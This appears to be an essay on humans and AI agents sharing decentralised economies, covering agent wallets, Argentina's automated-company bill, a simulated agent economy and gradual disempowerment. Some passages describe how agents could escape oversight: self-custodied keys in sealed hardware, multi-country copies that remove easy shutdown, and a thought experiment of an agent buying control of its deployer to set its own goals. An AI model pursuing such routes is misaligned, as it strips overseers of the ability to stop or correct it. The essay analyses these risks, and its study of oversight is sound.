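# Long-run coexistence of humans and AI agents under decentralised economic and political institutions

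## What coexistence means when AI agents can own, trade and earn

Long-run coexistence of humans and AI agents means a lasting order in which both trade, hold resources and make agreements under common rules, and in which people can still change the outcomes. The question has become practical because developers now build systems that carry out a general instruction through a series of transactions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of telling a system to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. They point out that markets depend on property, contract and company law, which people built for people, and that the identity and registration systems AI agents would need do not yet exist.

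An economy in which AI agents own, trade and earn is still mostly a prospect. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) compiled public statistics on AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, electricity use and jobs. They concluded that the preconditions for such an economy are visible, but they did not measure how much economic decision-making firms have handed to agents. Most claims about how people and agents might share an economy therefore rest on argument rather than practice.

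### Agents, principals and markets

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, for instance by buying, selling or signing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reprints, is broader. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat, and does not require many steps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that separates autonomy (how far the system works without outside direction), goal complexity (whether it can break a high-level objective into steps and adapt the plan over a long period) and action space (what its tools allow it to do). An agent's tools do not determine its autonomy, because the same payment tool can require confirmation or run unattended, depending on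 how somebody configured the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, sets its minimum for inclusion at systems that do most tasks independently but still rely on a principal for critical decisions.

A café owner might tell a purchasing system to keep the kitchen stocked within a weekly budget. The system compares suppliers, places orders and pays the bills, so it is an AI agent. The owner is its principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that answers for it. The agent also has economic agency, which is the practical ability to hold resources, make agreements and decide how to spend or invest, whether or not the law recognises it. In this case, the agent chooses which dairy to pay, even though the bank account is in the owner's name. It buys from a wholesale food market, which is a decentralised system because many parties make decisions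 under shared rules and none can command the rest. Gondauri and Batiashvili recall Friedrich Hayek's explanation that such systems work because prices coordinate knowledge that no single participant has in full.

Some proposals put the shared rules into software. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and update by a common procedure, which makes it hard for any one operator to alter past entries. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement when its conditions are met. It might hold a buyer's deposit and release it to the seller when delivery is confirmed, but it cannot inspect the goods, so it depends on whoever confirms the delivery. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts, and its members decide by vote, often in proportion to the tokens they hold. Cryptographic keys control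 money on a blockchain, and a valid signature works the same whether a person or a program produced it. This is why proposals for agents with their own money often include these tools.

### Acting for someone, acting unsupervised, and owning

Discussions of AI agents often run together whether the agent acts for someone, whether anyone supervises it, and whether it owns anything.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which carries duties of loyalty. One person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent gains power to affect the principal's legal relations (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). For example, an employee with authority to sign a lease can bind the company to it. Both parties in this definition are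 persons, and calling an AI system an "agent" does not give it the legal duties of one.

People can supervise an AI agent more closely in some functions than in others. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, an untested workshop proposal, Donnat splits an agent's autonomy into eight functions, including perception, planning, decision-making, execution and the direction of other agents. An agent that plans freely but needs a person to press "send" carries different risks from one that follows a fixed script and sends everything itself, even if both would get the same overall autonomy score. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) also distinguish autonomy as a capability (what the agent could do well alone) from autonomy as a right (what somebody has allowed it to do). In their view, whoever grants the right accepts responsibility for the results, as a car owner does when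 leaving all the driving to software.

Ownership determines which assets a court can take from whom. Hadfield and Koh note that if AI agents became legal persons, able to sue and be sued, the law would have to require them to hold, in their own names, assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

Autonomy and ownership are already separate in ordinary life. A fund manager invests clients' money with little daily supervision but owns none of it. A child can own a house while a trustee makes every decision about it. Donnat's main worked example is a trading agent that reads the news, forms its own view of the market and picks strategies without asking anyone, while the firm that runs it sets the position limits and bears all the liability. That agent is highly autonomous but has no legal standing, so a ban on agent ownership, if prompted by fear of unsupervised agents, would not affect it.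 A legislature could also let agents own property but still require a human signature on every sale.

### Why decentralisation changes the problem

A firm's owner can require a person to sign every contract. A government can impose human oversight on many firms at once, as the EU does in Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). But no single authority can impose such a rule on everyone in a market that spans many firms, platforms and jurisdictions, and a firm that slows its agents for human review may lose business to one that does not.

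People can also lose control of agents without anyone deciding to give it up. In Donnat's trading example, a thought experiment, competition leads the firm's managers to lift the position limits and let the agent trade derivatives. Separately, regulators allow automated entities to make binding commitments through special legal wrappers, and clearing houses begin to accept positions directly from agents. Each step is reasonable for the party that takes it, but together they let the agent enter binding obligations, which then spread through a network of counterparties faster than people can follow. The mechanism is an old one in economics, and Donnat traces it to Thomas Schelling's work on individual choices that add up to a result nobody intended.

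In a decentralised order, human inclusion has to come from rules and incentives that many parties have their own reasons to keep. Registration shows how this could work. Hadfield and Koh observe that firms must register with a state in order to sue and be sued in its courts, and that without this neither side would be willing to contract. A supplier that refuses orders from any agent without an accountable human behind it does so to protect itself, but the refusal also keeps a human answerable. Before regulatory states existed, merchants of the commercial revolution protected themselves in a similar way, by keeping records of past conduct and forming clubs that could shut members out.

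Self-interest is a limited basis for coexistence, though. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by Pei (2025) in which players can manipulate the records of their own behaviour. In this model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives. That is a problem for AI agents, which can run indefinitely. Traders also keep rules that suit them, and these rules protect people outside the trade only if their interests happen to coincide with the traders'. People could lose influence in this way even while their incomes rise.

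### When participation counts as inclusion

Meaningful inclusion is human participation that can change an outcome, as opposed to formal approval. The idea builds on research into human oversight of AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. Adapted to an economy of agents, these conditions yield four tests: whether people have the relevant information, the time and competence to use it, the authority to change the outcome, and protection against losing that authority.

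Consider an employee who clicks "approve" on 500 payments a day that AI agents propose.

The screen shows a payee and an amount. To judge the payment, the employee would also need to know why the agent chose this supplier, which alternatives it rejected, and whether forty small payments this week went to companies with the same owner. The employee can't detect that last pattern from any single payment. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs (real-time oversight) from monitoring how a system behaves over many tasks (systemic oversight).

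Time is a bigger problem, because 500 approvals spread over eight hours without a break leave less than 58 seconds each. Software development offers some evidence of how people handle repeated approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding work and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These were coding commands, the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the numbers to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.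 Still, if the employee did no better with payments, about 95% of the bad ones would go through after the first hour.

A "reject" button may give an employee little authority. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system. If the agent can resubmit the payment in two halves, or has already placed a binding order for the goods, the employee can't stop the purchase by rejecting the payment. Data protection regulators face the same problem with automated decisions about individuals. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's regulator, the ICO, expects a trained reviewer who has discretion to alter the decision and acts before it takes effect. EU guidelines from 2018, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treat a decision as fully automated if the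 person involved has no actual influence on the result.

Protection against losing authority is easy to overlook because people can keep a formal right to intervene after losing the practical ability to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two such cases. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded volume and many processed the notices without proper review. An employee whose bonus depends on payments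 cleared per hour is in much the same position. Once agents hold capital, they could also threaten people's authority over them. Donnat sketches a deliberately extreme case in which an agent multiplies its earnings, borrows against them and buys a majority stake in the firm that deployed it, which gives it the power to set its own goals.

The employee who approves 500 payments a day will usually fail the tests of information and time, and may well fail all four, even though the firm's records show 500 human decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn against this outcome, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Under a better design, people would decide fewer and larger questions: which suppliers the agent may use, how much it may spend in a week, which payments are odd enough to need a person, and who can freeze the account. Anthropic's data lend this some support,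 since users rejected 39% of the plans its agent put to them but only 3% of individual permission requests, though a rejected plan may reflect taste as much as vigilance. But fewer checks are not always acceptable. For significant decisions about individuals, the ICO does not count ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement, because some decisions then receive no human check.

These findings and guidelines are about people who supervise a particular system inside an organisation. Applying the same tests to voters, shareholders or citizens in an economy full of agents is an extension by analogy.

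### Five arrangements

The proposals for a shared order describe five broad arrangements.

1. Agents remain extensions of people, and each one acts for a registered person or organisation that owns the assets and answers for the agent's conduct. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty here, since the law seldom holds anyone liable for actions that they could neither foresee nor control.
2. Agents become separate owners under a law common to them and to humans, with property, contracts and standing in court, much as companies have. Supporters hope that both sides would then have reason to keep the rules that protect them.
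3. Agents trade mainly with one another in an economy partly separate from the human one. Regulated crossing points control its permeability, meaning how freely money, goods and decisions pass between the two.
4. Agents run routine affairs while humans keep constitutional powers over them. Gondauri and Batiashvili describe a similar division under the name "human sovereignty", in which people retain responsibility for goals, limits, the interpretation of exceptions and the final override.
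5. Agents do most of the work, and humans live on what they own, through private shares, public funds or a claim on taxes. Human influence then rests on ownership, because others no longer need human labour.

A society could combine these arrangements. It might require any agent that deals with households to have a human principal, let other agents own property inside a partly separate economy, reserve constitutional powers for human voters and pay every citizen a dividend from the agents' profits. But some choices come before others. Donnat puts legal recognition before rules on banking, computing power or jobs, because those rules need some recognised party to apply to. Where agents are extensions of people, that party can be the principal.

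## How AI agents come to hold money, property and companies

An AI agent can gain control of money and other assets in three ways. A principal can let it spend the principal's money, a developer can give it a blockchain wallet whose keys nobody else holds, or it can run a company that owns the assets. In practice, these differ most in who can stop the agent and who pays for the harm it does.

### Spending a principal's money

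Delegated spending needs no new legal idea. The café owner from the earlier example could give the purchasing system a card with a weekly limit, access to a bank account, or a smart wallet, which is a blockchain account whose code sets spending rules such as a daily cap or a list of approved payees. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) treats such arrangements as delegation, in which a person or institution is still the legal principal and hands only the operation to software. Even when the software identifies a need for a data set or price feed on its own, Gong attributes the demand to the person or institution it serves.

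Some payment systems now let programs pay for services. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, documents a protocol called x402, in which a program pays for a web service over the same connection it uses to request it. The program pays in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

The owner can stop such an agent by cancelling the card or revoking the wallet's permissions, and the bank or wallet operator can usually block it too. But a confirmed blockchain payment cannot be refunded the way a card payment can, so limits the owner sets beforehand protect more money than stepping in later. The owner also pays for the agent's bad orders, but may have a claim against the supplier or the software's developer.

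Responsibility gets harder to trace when agents hire other agents. The café's system might pay a second agent to find cheaper milk, and the second might buy a price list from a third. Gong argues that the question is then whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate, which nobody can check without records of who authorised what. Gong proposes "bounded autonomy", under which designers should expand the set of actions people can safely delegate rather than the agent's discretion as such. This relies on registries of agents, payment receipts, audit logs and rules for passing a decision to a human.

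That is a design argument, and Gong does not test it. As evidence of adoption, Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% of UK financial firms already used AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

### Why US law looks for a person behind every act

US law recognises two kinds of legal person: human beings, and organisations such as companies that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. An AI system is neither, so a court has to attribute its actions to a legal person. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency classes a computer program as an instrumentality, or tool, of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way the user never anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed.

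Automated contracts also depend on attribution. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 upholds contracts formed by "electronic agents", provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An overnight milk order binds the café even if nobody read it, because the law treats the order as the café's own. If the order could not be attributed to anyone, the dairy would have delivered the milk with no other party to its contract.

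This works better for contracts than for accidents. The dairy only has to show that the order came from the café's system. A stranger harmed by the system must usually prove that somebody was at fault, and that claim is weaker when the user could foresee or control less of what the system did, which is the difficulty Hadfield and Koh raise.

### Wallets that only the agent controls

A program can hold money by itself because a blockchain accepts a program's signature just as it accepts a person's. If the program generates its own key and nobody else has a copy, it alone controls the money and is called a self-custodied agent. Gong explains that this is easier in decentralised finance (lending and exchange services that run as smart contracts) than in banking, because a bank has to identify its customer, screen for money laundering and settle who is liable before it opens an account. Software-controlled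 addresses can already use decentralised finance without these steps, though Gong adds that this does not make it safer.

An agent on an ordinary server can easily lose sole control of its key, because whoever administers the machine can read its memory and copy the key. To prevent this, developers use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read. They publish the agent's code and load it into the sealed area, where the code generates the key. The processor then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. Outsiders can check that this code matches the published version and see whether the published code contains any command for exporting the key or changing the program. If it contains none, even the developers cannot spend the money or alter the agent. In 2024 Nous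 Research, an AI company, and engineers at Flashbots, a blockchain research firm, demonstrated such an agent, which held the credentials to its own social media account and the key to its own wallet.

People can still stop an agent that is said to have "sole control" of its money in several ways. Sealed hardware prevents the operator from reading the program but not from switching off the machine, which strands the money if the only copy of the key was inside. An agent that relies on a commercial language model for its reasoning depends on the company that runs the model. The main stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, so an agent that keeps its savings in those coins is not self-custodied in the strict sense, whereas one that holds bitcoin may be. Researchers have also extracted secrets from sealed hardware several times, so the agent's control of its key depends on how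 secure the chip is. A developer could remove most of these weak points by running copies of the agent and its model on many machines in different countries, but that would be expensive and would remove the simplest ways to shut the agent down.

Compensating victims is a bigger problem. A court can order a person to hand over a key, but no person has the key to a self-custodied agent's wallet. The victim can sue whoever launched the agent, and a court applying US law would look for that person. But they may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt, so the victim might get nothing even if the wallet holds millions. Hadfield and Koh's condition for legal personhood, that agents hold assets a court can seize, would therefore exclude self-custodied agents unless someone deposited money elsewhere on their behalf.

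### Companies that an agent runs

An agent that controls a company's decisions can rent an office, hire a lawyer or own land in the company's name, because the company is a legal person. The agent does not need legal status of its own. A wallet does not give the agent a legal person to act through.

US law restricts this route to varying degrees. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The rules for limited liability companies are looser. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that a founder could create one, use its operating agreement to bind it to a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Other scholars dispute his reading of the statutes. Wyoming's 2021 law on DAOs lets members register one as a limited liability company and leave its management to an algorithm, but it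 required the underlying smart contracts to be updatable.

Registration affects who pays when a business causes harm. Creditors of a registered company can normally take the company's assets but not its owners' savings. Members of an unregistered DAO may not have this protection. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim against Lido DAO proceed on the theory that it was a general partnership, which would make its partners personally liable for its debts. The people behind an agent-run business therefore have a strong reason to register it as a company, and anyone it might harm has reason to ask how much money that company holds.

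### Argentina's automated company

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Senate a bill that would create a company form for this purpose and replace the company law in force since 1972. Current law does not provide for a company without persons, whether humans or legal entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is the bill's main sponsor.

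The bill introduces two relevant legal forms. Article 14 creates the *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company, which can do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents. It requires neither employees nor human resources "for its ordinary operation", in the wording Pessarini quotes in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* for the news agency EFE. Articles 258 to 265 give legal form to DAOs. La Nueva's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades* reports that these may be wholly or partly autonomous, with members' stakes in tokens and records on a blockchain. Pessarini writes that AI agents could create the protocol on which a DAO's governance and operation depend.

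Accounts differ on whether the original text allowed a company with no human at all. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) makes the claim in its title, and Pessarini writes that the bill gives legal personality to AI. The quoted words of article 14 only remove the need for staff in ordinary operation, and do not mention owners, directors or legal representatives. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out that the company, not the program that runs it, would be the legal person and would hold the rights, debts and property. But it also reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the text allowed AI agents to fill the seats on the board. Infobae reports that civil organisations opposed to the bill read it as requiring one nominal legal representative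 and no documented human supervision. These readings are compatible, because under the original bill the register would probably have named a human, but no human would have had to make decisions.

Other parts of the bill would make that gap hard to fill later. La Nueva reports that a company's own statutes would generally prevail over the law's default rules, and that public registries could not issue rules limiting what the law permits. A requirement that every automated company have a human supervisor would therefore probably have to come from Congress.

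Milei and Sturzenegger made their case in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied, and Milei answered him. Pessarini names Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among others who responded. Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. According to the civil organisations, he also called the plan an "experiment" and acknowledged that Argentine company law had nothing comparable. The two statements are in tension, since without precedents there is also little reason to think the companies would be as safe as ordinary ones.

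The main objection concerns liability. Pessarini explains that the bill gives companies operating with AI agents limited liability, so compensation for harm to others comes from the company's capital. If the harm was intentional, claimants can also seek the owners' personal wealth, and prosecutors can charge the owners. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI and corporate power, asks how anyone could establish intent or fault when the decision was made by algorithms, which have no will. In an ordinary company, emails and minutes may show that a director knew of a danger. An automated company might have no such director, so a rule based on human fault would protect its owners more as they handed over more decisions. A company with little capital could then cause far more harm than it could pay for, leaving victims to bear the remaining losses.

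The government drew on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, which did address this. According to Pessarini, Kargieman's proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, a jointly liable human committee and a switch to turn the company off if something went wrong. Joint liability would normally let a victim claim the full loss from any one committee member, who would then have to recover the others' shares. The insurance and the committee address who pays, and the supervisory bodies and the switch address who can stop the company. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist Pessarini interviewed, says the bill does not specify these elements and calls it "a delirium". Kargieman, who supports autonomous companies, told the Senate committee that they need more regulation than traditional ones, according to the civil organisations.

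Kargieman's design also has weaknesses. Committee members who risk their own savings have a reason to pay attention, but they would have as little time and information as the employee who approves 500 payments a day. An insurer would also have to price a risk with almost no claims history. The proposal still goes further than the bill, because it gives the victim somebody to sue and gives that person a way to prevent the harm.

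The government made a partial concession in August. iProfesional reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced that they wanted to require automated companies to have responsible humans, so that outsiders could identify someone who answers for the company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes automated companies as the main subject of the government's changes. A named human would help victims only if that person had money or insurance. Being named also would not give that person the power to stop the company, so they could be blamed for decisions they did not make.

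More than thirty organisations asked for both forms to be removed from the bill in a September letter to Bullrich, Infobae reports. They wanted the Senate to delete article 14 and articles 258 to 265, hold a public hearing, and rewrite article 102 to require documentation and prior human authorisation for any significant corporate act carried out with AI. They said the government had rejected all seventeen minimum conditions proposed at the first committee meeting in June. They also wanted any future regime for AI-run companies to be set out in a separate law with compulsory audits and insurance. Requiring prior authorisation is a stronger safeguard than requiring a nominal representative, but its effect depends on which acts count as significant. If the definition is broad, the person responsible will soon be approving hundreds of requests with little scrutiny.

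A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house, takes an intermediate approach. It would add new technological structures and share tokens to the existing company law, and its opening article provides for the responsibility of "determinable" human persons.

The government's company-law bill was still pending in December 2026. Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026) reports that Decree 1433/2026 called special sessions of Congress for 1 to 31 December and limited them to the matters in its annex. El Día Online's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* lists eleven items, and the bill is not among them, so Congress could not take it up that month unless the government widened the agenda.

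The bill rewrites all of company law and has drawn opposition for other reasons, so the delay does not only reflect objections to AI companies. Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* objects to six articles on grounds of provincial autonomy, and none of them concerns automated companies or DAOs. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja made similar complaints in committee, according to El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*.

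Some US states have legislated in the opposite direction. In 2022 Idaho barred legal personhood for AI, in a law that also covers animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Neither law clearly conflicts with an automated company of the Argentine kind, because the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would close that gap by also barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers. A legislature that wants humans to stay in charge of companies therefore has to regulate who may manage them.

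### An experiment with agents that hold balances

An August 2026 experiment offers some early evidence of what agents would do with resources of their own. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built small simulated worlds where language-model agents could work, send each other resources, talk and hold elections. They gave the agents no social or economic strategy to follow.

Each of the 24 main worlds had six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 units for each call to its model, and it dropped out for good when its balance reached zero. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles, and an automatic checker verified the solutions. Three puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, so if each went to a different agent,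 the other three agents had no work.

Zhang and Shang first ran a single world without work. Its agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders who picked packs of public resources, but they never sent each other energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, where there was work to do, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135.35 units, though they made none in two of those worlds. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, roughly half a day's upkeep. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that did not have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those made up the shortfall. Across all 24 worlds the researchers also confirmed 20 loans, each with a message about the debt and a repayment within a day.

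The main comparison tested whether giving election winners real power affected inequality. In half of the 12 worlds, the winner assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients (where 0 means perfect equality), one for access to puzzles and one for energy. This index was 0.085 higher when winners assigned the puzzles. The difference was 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds. The p-value was 0.025, equal to the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

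Nearly all of that increase came from energy holdings (0.149) and very little from access to work (0.020). Agents that had dropped out stayed in the index with a balance of zero, so part of the measured inequality comes from agents dropping out. Elected leaders assigned more work to themselves, but they also left fewer days without any assignment, and the longest period an agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average.

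In four further worlds, agents kept their energy balances but were no longer removed when the balance ran out. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and rescues fell from 12 to none. Agents still competed for office, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work. Removing the instruction to survive changed the number of rescues very little. The agents seem to have responded more to what a balance allowed them to do than to how the instructions described it.

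The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. In one exchange, a candidate promised another agent one of the three puzzles in return for its support, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise. A search of the messages for promises returned 169 possible matches, but these included requests and hypothetical offers. Zhang and Shang therefore counted a promise, loan or trade of votes only when the system's own records supported it. Auditors of a real market of agents would need similar access to records of payments and permissions, because a transcript alone could mislead them.

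The experiment does not show that agents can sustain an economy. Agents in the 12 main worlds solved only 62 puzzles and stayed in the world for about 11 days on average. An agent that made no calls to its model could have lasted 12 days on its starting balance. All income came from the researchers at fixed rates, so there were no customers or market prices.

The results also do not show that agents invent economic institutions from nothing, because the researchers supplied the transfer tool and the elections, and the models had learned from human writing that is full of loans and campaign promises. The finding that agents without work do not trade comes from one world, and Zhang and Shang do not claim that work is always enough to start trade. Real markets would add enforceable contracts, humans with competing interests, firms that own the agents, and thousands of different systems. None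 of the six-agent worlds contained a person who could lose money or influence, so they provide no evidence about how people would fare.

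## How human influence can shrink while everyone trades freely

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the most developed account of how people could lose influence in such an economy. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Firms, governments and individuals would hand tasks over to AI one after another because it did them better or more cheaply, and most of these decisions would benefit whoever made them. The account rests on argument, since no society has yet gone through the whole process.

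### Why economies and states have served people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, sue, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. A firm that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, and the wages turn those workers into customers worth serving. A government needs taxes, soldiers who obey orders and officials who carry out its policies, so it risks losing these if it mistreats the people who supply them. That risk is smaller for states that live on rents such as oil revenue. Ideas and customs need human attention to spread, and people tend to drop the ones that make their lives worse.

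AI could end this dependence. A firm whose agents design, sell and deliver its products loses little when its workers leave. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies and polices its streets with machines can stay in power even if it is unpopular. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, an idea can stay in circulation even if it benefits no one. Deliberate forms of influence weaken too, because a strike only works if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only works if the boycotters account for a good part of sales.

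People usually repair one institution with the help of another. When employers abuse workers, voters can demand a labour law, and when a government overreaches, independent businesses, newspapers and courts can resist it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these remedies at the same time. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for lighter rules, a government that depends on taxes from those companies has reason to agree, and AI-written media can make the arrangement seem normal. Some remedies could make things worse. If citizens ask the state to control AI companies, they give more power to a state that depends less on its citizens than it used to.

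Human influence can shrink without coercion, because a café that kept a person to buy its supplies would have higher costs than neighbours that used AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues think such competition, between countries as well as firms, would put those that held back from replacing people with AI at a disadvantage.

Disempowerment could be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, humans' share of influence over the economy and the state shrinks, even if their living standards rise. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose the ability to secure what they need. People living on generous public payments that nobody can vote to change would be relatively disempowered. If whoever controlled the payments stopped them and people had no other income, the disempowerment would be absolute.

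### A century of unequal growth

An illustrative calculation shows how far the human share could fall while people got steadily richer. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and AI agents with 1%. Human wealth grows by 3% a year and the agents' wealth by 10%, after each side has paid for whatever it consumes. If total wealth starts at 100, then after t years humans hold 99 × 1.03ᵗ and agents hold 1.10ᵗ, so:

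human share = (99 × 1.03ᵗ) ÷ (99 × 1.03ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ)

| Year | Human wealth | Agents' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 207 | 11 | 95% |
| 50 | 434 | 117 | 79% |
| 75 | 909 | 1,272 | 42% |
| 100 | 1,903 | 13,781 | 12% |

The agents overtake humans in wealth around year 70. After a century humans hold only 12% of the total, although they are 19 times richer than at the start. Most of the loss comes late, with the human share falling by about 4 percentage points in the first 25 years and by about 37 between years 50 and 75.

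In the example, humans become 19 times richer while total wealth grows 157-fold. If the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, because agents wanted sites for data centres and power stations, humans could buy only about an eighth as much land as at the start. Food grown on that land could also become expensive. Ordinary bidding for things in fixed supply can therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

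The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the gap in growth rates lasts for a hundred years. Agents might save more than people because they have no families to feed, but human savers would want to buy the same high-yielding assets, which would narrow the gap. If the agents' wealth grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, humans would still hold about 94% after a century, and the agents would need about 239 years to overtake them. The example also implies that annual growth in total wealth rises from about 3% to about 9%, which shortages of energy or land might prevent.

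The other assumptions, which concern institutions, are that agents transfer nothing to humans through taxes or gifts and that no human owns any of the agents' wealth. Proposals for taxes and public dividends would change the first assumption, and proposals for human shareholdings would change the second. Barriers between the two economies could limit how fast the agents' wealth grows or what it can buy. Constitutions and voting rules are meant to stop wealth from turning into political power, without changing the shares of wealth that humans and agents hold. Contract and property rights do not change any of the assumptions, but they could protect what people still own.

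### Counting who can decide

Wealth is an imperfect measure of influence, since a poor majority can outvote a rich minority. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look at decisions directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that no procedure for ranking options collectively meets certain conditions on people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*).

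Moon and Boudreaux describe power in terms of coalitions. Let N be everyone who takes part in a decision, whether human or AI, and let D be any group within N. In the usual definition, D is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever the others want. In symbols, D is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y:

if x ≻ᵢ y for every member i of D, then x ≻ y for the whole group

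Here "x ≻ᵢ y" means that member i prefers x to y. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the same idea to groups that combine their beliefs, calls a member who is decisive alone a dictator.

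Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three quantities over time. If H stands for the humans in N and M for the set of minimal decisive coalitions, one way to write them is:

- **Distribution of decisive coalitions:** which groups belong to M, and how many there are, |M|.
- **Minimal coalition size:** the number of members, |D|, in the smallest coalition in M.
- **Composition of minimal coalitions:** the human proportion of each one, |D ∩ H| ÷ |D|.

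They also identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement removes people from the group that decides. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power in that group. Under AI agenda control, people still make the final choice, but an AI system shapes which options they are given.

A committee that decides by majority shows how the first two work. The figures below follow from counting the possible coalitions.

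| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 humans, 4 AI agents | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 humans, 6 AI agents | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

Removing two of the five humans reduces both the number of minimal coalitions and their size, so the first two measures detect the change. Adding six AI agents increases the number of minimal coalitions from 10 to 462 and their size from three members to six, so power appears to be more widely spread. But the five humans can no longer pass any decision by themselves, even when they all agree, while the six agents can. Detecting this shift requires looking at who belongs to the coalitions as well as their number and size.

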